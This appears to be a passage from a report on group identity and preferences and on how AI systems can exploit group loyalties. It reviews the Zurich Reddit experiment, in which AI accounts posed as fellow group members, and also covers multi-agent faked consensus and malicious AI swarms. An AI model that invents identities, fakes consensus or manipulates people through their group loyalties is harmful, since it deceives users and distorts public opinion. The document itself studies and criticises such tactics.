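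A shift of one percentage point could also go unnoticed, because it is smaller than the error of most polls, yet it could decide a close election. The people most open to influence may be those who raise politics with a chatbot themselves, and we can learn nothing about them from campaign text messages. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But these users probably follow politics closely, and in Zaller's account such people receive the most messages and are also the quickest to reject those that conflict with their loyalties.

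## How group membership shapes what people want

Group loyalties affect what people choose as well as which messages they reject. Most people belong to several groups, and the one a person has in mind can change her choice even if nobody gives her an argument.

### Groups invented in a laboratory

Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, wanted to know how little it takes for people to favor their own group. In one experiment in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971), 48 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 looked at paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The researchers told each boy that he was in either the group that preferred Klee or the group that preferred Kandinsky, but they assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided points worth money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups.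 He couldn't give any points to himself.

The boys favored their own group, even when that meant fewer points for it. In one set of options, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, 7 and 1, or something in between, such as 13 each. The first option gives the most points to his own group and the most in total. But many boys moved toward 7 and 1, which gave their group fewer points but kept it ahead of the other. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, a summary by a network of researchers who promote reproducible science, also stresses that participants gave up the largest joint payout.

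The boys can't have arrived with a wish to help people who like Klee, so this looks like a preference constructed within minutes. However, each boy's own payment depended on what the others gave him, and he may have expected his group to favor him in return. In that case he only wanted money and thought favoring his group would help him get it. David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (1993) tested this by promising participants a fixed payment that nobody else could affect, and the favoritism disappeared. A later review by Daniel Balliet and colleagues (2014) found that favoritism is weaker without this mutual dependence but doesn't vanish. Expected favors seem to explain much of the effect, but not all of it.

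*Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviews minimal group experiments going back to 1970. Some of its strongest evidence is that people discriminate more or less depending on which norms the experimenter brings to mind.

### How an identity comes to mind

Tajfel and John Turner explained the results with social identity theory, which holds that people get part of their self-esteem from their groups, so they compare their group with others and want it to come out ahead. This would explain why a boy might prefer 7 points for his own group and 1 for the other over 19 for his own and 25 for the other. Turner and others later developed self-categorization theory, which explains how groups influence people's judgments more generally.

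The resident voting on a housing project might be a former renter who has bought her flat but still belongs to the tenants' association. According to the theory, the situation first brings one of her identities to mind. Which one depends partly on her, since people who identify strongly with a group readily think of themselves as members, and partly on how well the identity fits the situation. "Tenant" fits a debate in which tenants and homeowners disagree with each other more than among themselves and each group takes the side people expect.

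Once she has the category "tenant" in mind, she sees herself less as an individual and more as a typical tenant. She then works out what tenants think of the project from what other tenants say or what she knows about the group. Finally, she treats their view as evidence of what is right, because she expects people like her to see things as she does.

Older theories treated group influence mainly as pressure, with people going along to win approval while privately keeping their own view. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, argues that this misses cases where members change their minds because they trust their group to be right. If the resident trusts her group in this way, either her belief about rents or the weight she gives to quiet could change.

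An experiment that Spears describes shows that the topic of a discussion can determine which group identity influences people's views. Martin Lea and colleagues (2007) put people into groups of four, each with a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. When they discussed whether British food is bad, the British and the Dutch moved further apart, each toward the view typical of their nationality. When the same groups discussed whether television should show more sport, the men and the women moved apart instead.

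The boundaries of a group can also move. In research by Barbara David and Turner, radical feminists influenced moderate feminists when the researchers described the radicals as part of the same movement, but not when they described them as a rival group. Someone who wants to influence moderates can therefore start by changing whom the moderates see as part of their own group.

### Conformity aloud and in private

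In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People who did the task alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but 76% of those who heard the actors agreed with them at least once. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) repeated the task and varied who the actors were.

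The participants were psychology students, and there were three actors in each session. The experimenter introduced them either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history. On 9 of the 18 trials, all three gave the same wrong answer. Some participants then answered aloud, while others wrote their answers down privately. InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, a summary for students, gives the average number of times participants went along with the wrong answer, which works out to these percentages:

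| Actors introduced as | Participant answered aloud | Participant answered in private |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology students (in-group) | 58% | 33% |
| Ancient history students (out-group) | 8% | 26% |

The overall rate, 32%, is the average of all four conditions. The experiment had no condition without groups, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 58% and 8% comes from people following their own group and how much from resisting the other one. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), which found a weaker version of the pattern in groups of AI agents, mistakenly cites the 32% as people's rate when no groups are mentioned.

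The gap was 50 points when people answered aloud and about 7 when they answered in private, which was not statistically significant. With only about a dozen students in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real private effect. Still, the groups mostly changed what people were willing to say in front of others. Students also agreed with the historians more often in private than aloud, so some of them may have been hiding their agreement. This fits the older idea of pressure better than the idea that people adopt their group's view, although Abrams and colleagues also found that participants became less sure of their own judgment when their in-group disagreed with them.

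If the same holds for the resident, her association would influence her more at a public meeting with a show of hands than in a polling booth. She also cares about the outcome, whereas Asch's participants had little reason to care about the length of a line. *The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014) points out that about a quarter of those participants never conformed, and that participants overall gave the right answer twice as often as they went along with the wrong one. It cites later research in which people who held a minority view on a social issue that mattered to them hardly conformed and were more likely to push back.

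### Identity as a source of utility

Economists have tried to add groups to their models without giving up individual preferences. Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, make a person's utility depend on her self-image as well as on what she and others do:

utility = U(own actions, others' actions, self-image)

self-image = I(own actions, others' actions; categories, characteristics, prescriptions)

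The categories are the groups to which a person assigns herself and others. The prescriptions are each group's rules for how members should behave and its ideal of what a member should be like. Her self-image improves when her characteristics and actions match the ideal. It also depends on her group's status and on whether other people follow the rules. Akerlof and Kranton give the example of graduates who donate to their old university rather than where the money would do the most good.

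"Economics and Identity" illustrates its model with a society in which everyone thinks of themselves as "Green" and Greens should do Activity One. Suppose a woman would gain 4 units of utility from Activity Two and none from Activity One, but would lose 3 in self-image by breaking the rule. If nobody punishes her, she does Activity Two, for a net gain of 1. But this makes a neighbor feel less Green, and he loses 2. If he can repair his self-image by punishing her, and doing so takes 1 from him and 2 from her, he will. If she expects this, she would lose 3 + 2 = 5 by doing Activity Two and gain only 4, so she does Activity One. Her taste for Activity Two hasn't changed, but nobody could discover it by watching what she does.

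The model also allows for manipulation. Akerlof and Kranton note that some people have an incentive to change how people with a given identity are expected to behave. They give advertising as the obvious case, with Marlboro as an example. An advertiser who links a cigarette to masculinity makes smoking more rewarding for men who want to feel masculine, without telling them anything about the cigarette. People can also choose some of their identities, although society limits that choice.

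*Akerlof and Kranton on identity* (2012), a post on the philosophy of social science blog Understanding Society, agrees that identity affects ordinary decisions but doubts that an extra term in a utility function can capture how. It suggests, as one alternative, that people absorb whole systems of emotion from the culture they grow up in. If so, identity might affect how someone perceives a choice before she weighs any payoffs. The objection is reasonable, but the post offers no rival model that makes predictions.

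### The salience calculation

In the simplest version of Akerlof and Kranton's model, a person's categories are taken as given. In self-categorization theory, a person thinks of herself in terms of different categories at different times. To combine these ideas, suppose the resident's belief about lower rents stays at 0.4. When she thinks as a tenant, she weights the loss of quiet at 0.6, and the project scores 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1. When she thinks as a homeowner, she weights it at 1.2, perhaps because noise would make her flat harder to sell, and the project scores 4 − 6 = −2.

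Let s be the salience of "tenant", from 0 if she is thinking only as a homeowner to 1 if she is thinking only as a tenant. Her overall score is then

s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−2) = 3s − 2

and she votes yes only if s is above 2/3. The score of −1 with which she began corresponds to a salience of 1/3. If a leaflet addressed to "our members" raises it to 0.7, the score becomes +0.1 and she votes yes. The leaflet hasn't changed what she believes about rents, or how much she minds noise as a tenant or as a homeowner.

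This makes a baseline hard to find, because s has no neutral value. Describing the project as "rental housing" on the ballot paper raises s, while mentioning "property owners" lowers it. Putting the polling station in the association's hall might also affect it. A regulator could compare her vote with how she would have voted without the leaflet, but that hypothetical vote would also depend on whatever else had reminded her of one group or the other that day.

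The formula blends the two identities, but she may think as only one of them at a time, in which case s would be the share of occasions on which she thinks as a tenant. With an s of 0.6, the blended score is −0.2 and she always votes no, but if she switches between identities, she would say yes on 60% of occasions. A pollster who interviewed her repeatedly would probably record the switching as noise, even though each answer reflected a consistent set of preferences.

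Giampaolo Bonomi, Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini (2021) propose that identifying with a group changes people's beliefs instead. In their model, a voter identifies with an economic or cultural group, depending on which political conflict is most prominent, and shifts her beliefs toward the stereotype of that group. This could explain why some people who lose income want less redistribution. If the loss makes a cultural conflict more prominent, such as one over immigration, a conservative worker may come to see herself as a cultural conservative rather than as working-class. She then adopts the typical conservative's beliefs about redistribution too, although she would now gain more from it.

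A simplified version of their idea gives the same formula for the housing vote. Suppose the weight on quiet is always 1, but the resident thinks the chance of lower rents is 0.6 when she thinks as a tenant and 0.3 when she thinks as a homeowner. The scores are again 6 − 5 = +1 and 3 − 5 = −2, and the scores in between are again 3s − 2. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to remind her of each identity in turn and ask each time how likely lower rents are. If she says 0.4 both times, the leaflet works through her weights.

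### Reminding people who they are

Researchers test the effect of salience by priming an identity, which means bringing it to mind before people choose. Daniel Benjamin, James Choi and Joshua Strickland (2010) did this with questionnaires, then asked people to choose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later, and between safe and risky payments. Asian American participants made more patient choices after questions that reminded them of their ethnicity. Results for Black participants differed between immigrants and non-immigrants, and reminding people of their gender had no effect on patience or risk-taking.

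Patience is usually thought to be a basic feature of a person's preferences, so it would be notable if a few questions could change it. But the results for ethnicity are only suggestive and need replication, because there were at least six comparisons, covering three identities and two kinds of choice. If none of the effects were real, the chance that at least one would still pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

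In a better-known experiment, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Each winning toss could earn them $20, so they had a reason to lie, and the researchers could detect lying only in the group average. Before the tosses, half answered questions about their job and the other half about everyday matters such as leisure. Those asked about their job reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, compared with 51.6% for the others. The researchers found no such effect in people from other industries.

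The researchers concluded that the culture of banking favors dishonesty. In the salience model's terms, thinking as a banker reduced the weight people gave to honesty. But each group had only about 640 tosses. If everyone had reported honestly, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2.8 points between groups of that size, and the observed difference of 6.6 points is a little over twice that.

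Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019) used the same method with 768 bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region, and found that thinking about work didn't make them significantly more dishonest. Some groups of bankers were more honest than others whichever questions they answered. The original result may have been a fluke, or the bank in that study may have had an unusual culture. In self-categorization theory, the effect of an identity depends on the group's norms, which can differ between banks, so the theory is compatible with the second explanation. This also makes the theory hard to refute with priming experiments, because unless researchers measure a group's norms beforehand, they can explain a failed replication by saying the norms were different.

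### Party cues

Political parties provide better evidence, because researchers know what each party stands for and can test many issues at once. Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed liberal and conservative students a proposal for a welfare program. The generous version paid a family with one child about $800 a month, and the strict version paid $250. When the proposal didn't mention parties, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. But when students read that their own party backed a program and the other party opposed it, they supported it whether it was generous or strict. They thought they had judged the program on its content, and that other people followed their party.

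Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) tested whether Republicans would follow a real politician to either side of an issue. Donald Trump had at various times taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so the researchers could truthfully tell some Republicans that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many followed him, whichever position they were told he held. The most likely to do so were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who called themselves conservatives. That last group is surprising, since a conservative who is guided by principle should resist a liberal policy whoever proposes it. Some people may call themselves conservative to express which group they belong to rather than which policies they favor.

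A party cue can influence people by giving them information, without appealing to their identity. Someone who knows little about a welfare program may reasonably assume that a party she usually agrees with has looked into it, and trust its position. This would change her belief about the program but not her preferences, and it fits the finding that people with little political knowledge follow cues the most. Strong partisans may instead follow cues because disagreeing with their side feels like disloyalty.

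Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested whether people dismiss arguments that contradict their party's leader, as they should if loyalty distorts their judgment. The study used 4,531 American participants, 24 policy issues and 48 persuasive messages. Some people learned the position of their leader, Trump or Joe Biden, some read a message arguing for the opposite position, and some did both. The leaders' positions often had more effect than the messages, but the messages worked about as well on people who knew that their leader disagreed as on people who didn't.

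Suppose a message moves people 5 points toward a policy and their leader's opposition moves them 8 points away. If loyalty blocked the message, people who got both would end up 8 points lower. Tappin and colleagues' results imply that they would end up about 3 points lower, because the two effects add together. At least when people sit down and read the message, this conflicts with Zaller's claim that they reject messages at odds with their loyalties. The results also suggest that a good argument could partly undo an appeal to the group.

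Campaigners seem to appeal to identity. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Political Advertising on Facebook During the 2022 Australian Federal Election*, found that the major parties' ads concentrated on party names and opponents, while smaller parties' ads concentrated on issues. They interpreted the major parties' ads as trying to strengthen existing loyalties and the smaller parties' ads as trying to build new identities around a cause. They didn't measure whether either approach worked.

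### Identities that follow politics

So far the identities have stayed fixed while their salience changed. Political scientists usually treat religion, ethnicity, class and sexual orientation as fixed too, and use them to explain how people vote. Patrick Egan (2020) found that people's politics also influence how they identify. He compared how the same Americans described themselves in General Social Survey interviews four years apart.

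Small but significant shares of people had changed their answers, and their earlier politics predicted the direction. Liberals and Democrats tended to move toward identities common among Democrats, such as having no religion, and conservatives and Republicans toward ones common among Republicans, such as being a born-again Christian. Egan's explanation is that politics has itself become an identity, and that people adjust their other identities to resemble a typical member of their side.

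Survey errors could produce the same pattern. If a conservative who has always been born-again answers incorrectly in the first interview and correctly in the last, she will seem to have changed her religious identity to fit her politics. And a person who starts to call herself non-religious may have stopped believing years earlier. But even a change in the label matters, since self-categorization theory predicts that she will now look to other non-religious people to learn what to think.

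A model with fixed identities would miss influence that changes the identities themselves. In the housing example, a campaign could make the resident's identity as a tenant more salient for a week, or it could persuade her over several years that she isn't a homeowner at heart. She might then eventually leave the homeowners' mailing list, make friends at the tenants' association and hear fewer reminders of being a homeowner. Her tenant identity would then stay salient without further effort from the campaign.

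### Acting as a person like oneself would

Some researchers think that models of how people decide should start from social influence instead of individual preferences. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, build on work by the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen. The paper models people as if they decide by answering three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this? The researchers don't think people literally ask themselves these questions.

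In this model, the brain works somewhat like a language model. It retrieves relevant memories, adds what the person currently perceives, and predicts what someone like her would do next, which she then does. Nothing in the model measures how good an outcome is, so there is no utility to maximize. If Alice is hungry and likes apples, she will probably eat the apple in front of her. If she remembers that a friend asked her to save it, she will probably eat a banana instead.

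Preferences in this model come mostly from other people. Someone whose family played folk music has many happy memories of listening to it, so she concludes that she is the kind of person who likes folk music and chooses it. Standard economic models have difficulty explaining this because they start with a taste and derive the behavior from it. The idea also fits the experiments in which people came to prefer a vacation destination after they thought they had picked it. With enough repetition, the conclusion becomes automatic. Someone who has long been encouraged to eat vegetables may come to think of herself as a vegetarian, after which a sale on meat has no effect on her.

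Leibo and colleagues define preference relative to an influence. Under influence u, a person prefers x to y if she is more likely to choose x than y when she has only u in mind. Different influences can therefore produce different rankings, and together these preferences can form a circle. In their example of someone choosing a vacation, her health-conscious side prefers a beach to the mountains, her adventurous side prefers the mountains to a cultural trip, and her intellectual side prefers a cultural trip to the beach. No fixed utility function can represent all three preferences, because a utility function ranks the options in a single order.

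A travel agent who knew that her preferences ran in a circle could sell her any of the three trips by changing the order of the questions. If the agent first offers the beach or the mountains, she picks the beach, and then the cultural trip over the beach. If the agent starts with the mountains and the cultural trip, she picks the mountains, and then the beach over the mountains. If the agent starts with the cultural trip and the beach, she picks the cultural trip, and then the mountains over the cultural trip. The agent tells her nothing false, and she follows a real preference at every step.

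There is still a good case for keeping individual preferences in the model. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behavior and that reward-based theories can explain all the same facts. They argue that their own theory is simpler because reward-based theories need extra assumptions about where rewards come from. But most of their theory's explanation is hidden inside a predictor trained on a huge amount of experience. They also assume that this predictor's choices reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences", which brings back much of what they wanted to leave out. And because their model can produce any behavior given the right memories, it is as hard to refute as Stigler and Becker's theory of fixed tastes.

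The circular vacation choices don't settle the matter either. A model in which each identity has its own utility function, and each pair of options brings one identity to mind, predicts the same choices. This model still assumes that people have preferences, and it explains the circular choices by changes in which identity is salient, as in the housing vote.

The evidence on conformity and risk also supports keeping the concept of individual preferences. Some of Asch's participants never gave in to the group. In the study by Frey and colleagues, people's general willingness to take risks stayed fairly stable over six months, although they must have identified with many different groups in that time. Leibo and colleagues can attribute these differences between people to each person's own memories, since their theory allows for influences that few others share. But most people use "preference"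 to mean a stable, personal tendency to choose some things over others, wherever it came from.

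## AI systems that appeal to a group or imitate one

An AI system can use people's group loyalties in at least four ways. It can address someone as a member of a group, as the leaflet to "our members" does in the housing example, or it can pose as a fellow member. It can run many accounts at once, so that one view looks like the group's consensus. It can also offer people a new group to belong to. Human campaigners do all of this too, but software makes it easy to write a separate message for each voter and to keep posting as hundreds of invented people.

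| Approach | What the system has to know | What may change in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing someone as a member | Which groups she belongs to, and which of them favors the desired choice | Which identity she has in mind |
| Speaking as a fellow member | How members talk and what experiences they share | How much she trusts the speaker |
| Simulating a consensus | What the group is discussing, but little about her | What she thinks other members believe |
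| Offering a new group | What kind of company she is looking for | Which groups she belongs to, and whom she listens to |

### Addressing someone as a member

Political campaigns often use data about voters to send different messages to different people, a practice known as microtargeting. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) ran an early test of whether language models make it more effective. GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people, and some of the messages were tailored to the reader's personal details. The messages were persuasive, but the tailored ones were not detectably more persuasive than the others.

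Later work mostly agrees. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) describes large 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues and by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. It reports that both teams attributed chatbots' persuasiveness to the amount of information they supply, not to tailoring. In a debate experiment with 820 people, those who debated GPT-4 when it had basic demographic details about them had about 82% higher odds of moving toward their opponent's view than those who debated a human. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. These results seem to suggest that tailoring helped, but one significant result and one nonsignificant result don't show that the details made the difference.

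Tailoring can also go wrong if the data are inaccurate. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which found that AI-written donation appeals can do better than human ones, warns that mismatched personalization might backfire. For example, a tenant who gets a letter addressed to proud homeowners may trust the sender less than one who gets a generic letter.

If some kinds of people were much easier to persuade than others, campaigns could target them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences among 1,523 Americans, who considered proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. On some topics, they first talked to a language model for three minutes. Models instructed to argue for one side moved people toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than models that only discussed the topic. Discussion alone had no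 detectable effect.

Five of the six traits the researchers tested made no reliable difference: trust in language models, familiarity with them, belief in their neutrality, interest in politics, and the range of news a person follows. The sixth was party, and people moved about 6 points less when the model argued against their own party's side. This result contradicted both the researchers' prediction and their pilot study. It was statistically significant only when they pooled all the conversations, so they want to see it replicated. It also fits poorly with the finding by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand that arguments work about as well when people know their party's leader disagrees.

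None of these models had instructions to appeal to anyone's identity, so the experiment doesn't rule out that such appeals work. But microtargeting depends on people responding differently from one another, and Aldahoul and colleagues found few such differences. They did not test whether religion, ethnicity or class influenced persuasion.

An appeal that crosses group lines may persuade even better. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, by Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), 1,265 people rated how much they believed political statements, read three responses and could then change their ratings. In the treatment group, one of the three responses came from a bot that wrote as "an informed citizen", argued for the truth and cited news articles. People in that group moved 0.35 points toward the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10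 in the control group.

The shift was larger when the bot cited outlets with mixed political leanings than when they all leaned the same way. This makes sense, because outlets that usually disagree have less reason to repeat each other's errors. But the researchers didn't assign the sources at random. Mixed sources appeared in 241 rounds, compared with 962 for a single leaning, and they may have been more common for statements that were easier to settle. The single leaning also wasn't always the reader's own, so the result doesn't show that mixed sources are more persuasive than sources that share the reader's leaning.

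### Speaking as a fellow member

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk to assistants with assigned personalities and opinions. Participants preferred the assistants that shared their opinions and found them more trustworthy. The trust an assistant earns by agreeing with someone on one subject might help it change their mind on another.

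In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) tested shared identity more directly in a pilot study with 29 people. Participants read about Save the Children and said how much of their payment they would donate, up to $5. They then discussed donating with five AI agents that favored it, and chose an amount again. The agents' profiles matched the participant's ethnicity, gender, age and occupation for 13 people and differed from the participant's for the other 16.

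Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 with matching agents, and from $0.16 to $0.38 with mismatched agents. People with matching agents also felt more pressure to donate, even though the study did not hide that the agents were artificial. More of them raised their donation (8 of 13, compared with 4 of 16), and the difference was barely statistically significant by the researchers' test. Under an exact test, which suits such small groups better, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if identity made no difference. The study also had no group whose agents lacked an identity, so it isn't clear whether matching profiles encouraged donations or mismatched ones discouraged them.

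### The Zurich experiment

In the best-known case of AI accounts posing as people with a particular identity, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account wrote "as a Black man" to criticize the Black Lives Matter movement and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second language model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts so that the reply could be tailored to them.

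These identities suggested that the writer belonged to a group, and they also gave readers invented evidence. When someone says she has worked in a shelter, readers may reasonably give weight to her account of what happens there.

The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas". Users award a delta to a comment that has changed or seriously challenged their view, and the accounts received about one for every 13 comments. The researchers estimated that their comments were three to six times as persuasive as those of human users. Tailored comments did about as well as generic ones, while comments from a model trained to imitate the forum's own successful replies did about half as well, so neither tailoring nor imitation seems to explain the result. The comparison with human users is rough because they choose which posts to answer, and none of these comparisons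 isolates the effect of the invented identities.

The researchers said they couldn't tell users about the AI without ruining the study, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. They said they would have been happy to help researchers who asked first.

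Researchers normally have to inform participants of a study's risks, even low ones, because participants are providing a service, says Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee warned that it would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised telling participants as much as possible, according to iAfrica. Afterwards the university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying that the study "yields important insights" and that the risks were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

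### Simulating a consensus

An argument may be more persuasive when several speakers take turns presenting it. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, and the only difference was how many agents took turns presenting them.

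When the agents disagreed with participants, those who faced three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away. Five agents had no more effect than three, and some participants who faced five moved further from the agents' position. When the agents agreed with participants, the five-agent group ended up with more extreme views than the three-agent group.

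Song and colleagues suggest that some participants pushed back because five opposing agents felt like a threat to their freedom to decide. They didn't test this explanation, but their questionnaire results fit it. Participants felt more pressure to agree with three or five agents than with one, but didn't report that the larger groups informed them more. One participant compared the five agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". People may have seen the agents as a single system repeating itself, which is awkward to contradict but no more likely to be right than if it had spoken once.

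The evidence for the shift itself is fairly weak. Each group had only about 30 people, and the number of agents significantly affected opinions on video games but not on self-driving cars. Part of the gap between the one-agent and three-agent groups also exists because the one-agent group moved in the wrong direction.

In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) varied how many agents in a group opposed a participant. Each of the 127 participants chatted with three agents for four rounds about a question of fact and four rounds about a question of values. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed the participant and two were supportive. The third began the same way, but the two supporters changed sides, one in the third round and the other in the fourth.

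On questions of fact, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents opposed the participant. When the agents switched gradually, confidence rose later, as if people took each switch as new evidence. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. So an apparent consensus may change what people think is true more than what they want.

But Lee and Lee's clearest results are for absolute change, which counts shifts away from the agents' position as well as toward it. People who faced three opponents probably also heard more arguments, whereas Song and colleagues kept the arguments the same. Some participants suspected that the agents were working together and became more convinced of their own view. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and paid more attention to the dissenter.

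Following a consensus can be sensible. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people in Japan make predictions across three tasks, one of which was to predict whether a person in a profile earned more than $50,000 a year. After answering, they saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and could change their answers. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one. Five advisers did not significantly improve accuracy over one on any task.

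Unanimity had a much larger effect than the number of advisers. On the income task, people who had first answered differently from the advisers switched 84% of the time when all three agreed, compared with 44% when they were split. Switching helped when the advisers were right. But when all three were wrong, participants who had first answered correctly kept their answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser disagreed with the other two.

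Agreement among advisers is stronger evidence when the advisers are independent. Three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time will all be right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. If they agree on a yes-or-no question, they are therefore right with probability 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. Three copies of one such adviser always agree and are right only 70% of the time. The user sees three matching answers in both cases. Tsuchiya and Baba trained their advisers on the same data, so theirs were somewhere between independent advisers and copies.

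### AI swarms

Someone who controls many accounts can exploit this gap. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe how groups of AI-controlled accounts might do this. A swarm, as they define it, maintains lasting identities with memories and works toward a shared goal while varying what each account says. It adapts to people's reactions, needs little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

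Their argument starts from the claim that people's opinions respond more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. A swarm could post the same view in communities that have little contact with one another, using each community's own language, and then like and repeat it. A reader who saw the view in several places would think that many people had reached it independently. Real users would pass it on, making the agreement partly genuine. Over time, accounts that never leave could change a community's vocabulary, symbols and sense of who belongs.

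The experiments with small groups of agents support parts of this argument but also suggest a limit. Song and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to AI, and five agents did no better than three. A successful swarm would hide that it was artificial, which might keep people from discounting it. But people in Lee and Lee's experiment who suspected coordination held to their views, so a swarm that looked too unanimous could also fail to persuade.

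Schroeder and colleagues separate what researchers have documented from what they expect. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that language models will absorb them in training. But the best-studied older operation, run by Russia's Internet Research Agency on Twitter in 2016, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some limits of such human-run campaigns. Better writing alone wouldn't solve the problem of reaching people, though, which was also the main obstacle for campaign chatbots.

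*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It predicts that mixed operations will come first, in which people supply local knowledge and strategy while AI translates, produces content in volume and maintains personas. In one state-backed campaign it cites, the use of AI coincided with more articles and no detected loss of credibility. The paper is mainly about Mali and Ethiopia, where only a minority of people are online. Journalists and officials there who treat social media as a measure of public opinion could mistake a faked online consensus for the view of the country.

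### Offering a new group

The evidence is most limited for AI systems that give people a new group. Tajfel's schoolboys favored a group they had belonged to for only minutes, so joining a new group can quickly affect choices, at least when members expect favors from one another. Some of Song and colleagues' participants felt left out when the agents agreed with each other, which suggests that people can want to belong to a group they know is artificial. Neither finding shows that anyone would stay in such a group for months or adopt its values.

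A system could also change whom people listen to without offering a group of its own. In the experiment by Proma and colleagues, participants chose three accounts to follow after each round. About 70% of the treatment group followed the bot at least once. Excluding the bot, the people the treatment group followed seemed to hold more accurate beliefs than those the control group followed. Their average error was 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 for the control group's choices. The researchers conclude that the bot led people to seek out others who agreed with it.

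The way they calculated the averages may explain much of this gap. They left out the most accurate account each person followed, which was the bot for anyone who followed it and a human for everyone in the control group. Suppose someone in the control group follows three people with errors of 1, 2 and 3. Leaving out the best gives an average error of 2.5. If someone in the treatment group follows the bot and a random two of those three people, leaving out the bot gives an error of 2 on average. The gap is then 0.5, close to the measured 0.46, even though the bot had no influence on which people that person chose.

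### Harm to a group norm

Faked agreement can change how a whole group behaves without changing any member's private preferences. Suppose a tenants' association has 100 members with mild doubts about a new building. One will object publicly once she has seen one objection, another once he has seen two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 100. Nobody wants to go first, so the association stays quiet. Then a fake member posts an objection. The first member joins in, which makes two objections, so the second does too, and eventually all 100 have objected.

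A regulator who examines members one at a time would ask whether each would have objected without the fake post, given what everyone else was saying. For 99 of the 100, the answer is yes, because the other members' objections were enough. Only the last member also needed the fake post. But if the regulator removes the post for everyone at once, nobody objects. Examining members one at a time therefore identifies only one of the 100 people affected, and misses the member who reacted directly to the fake post and set off the rest.

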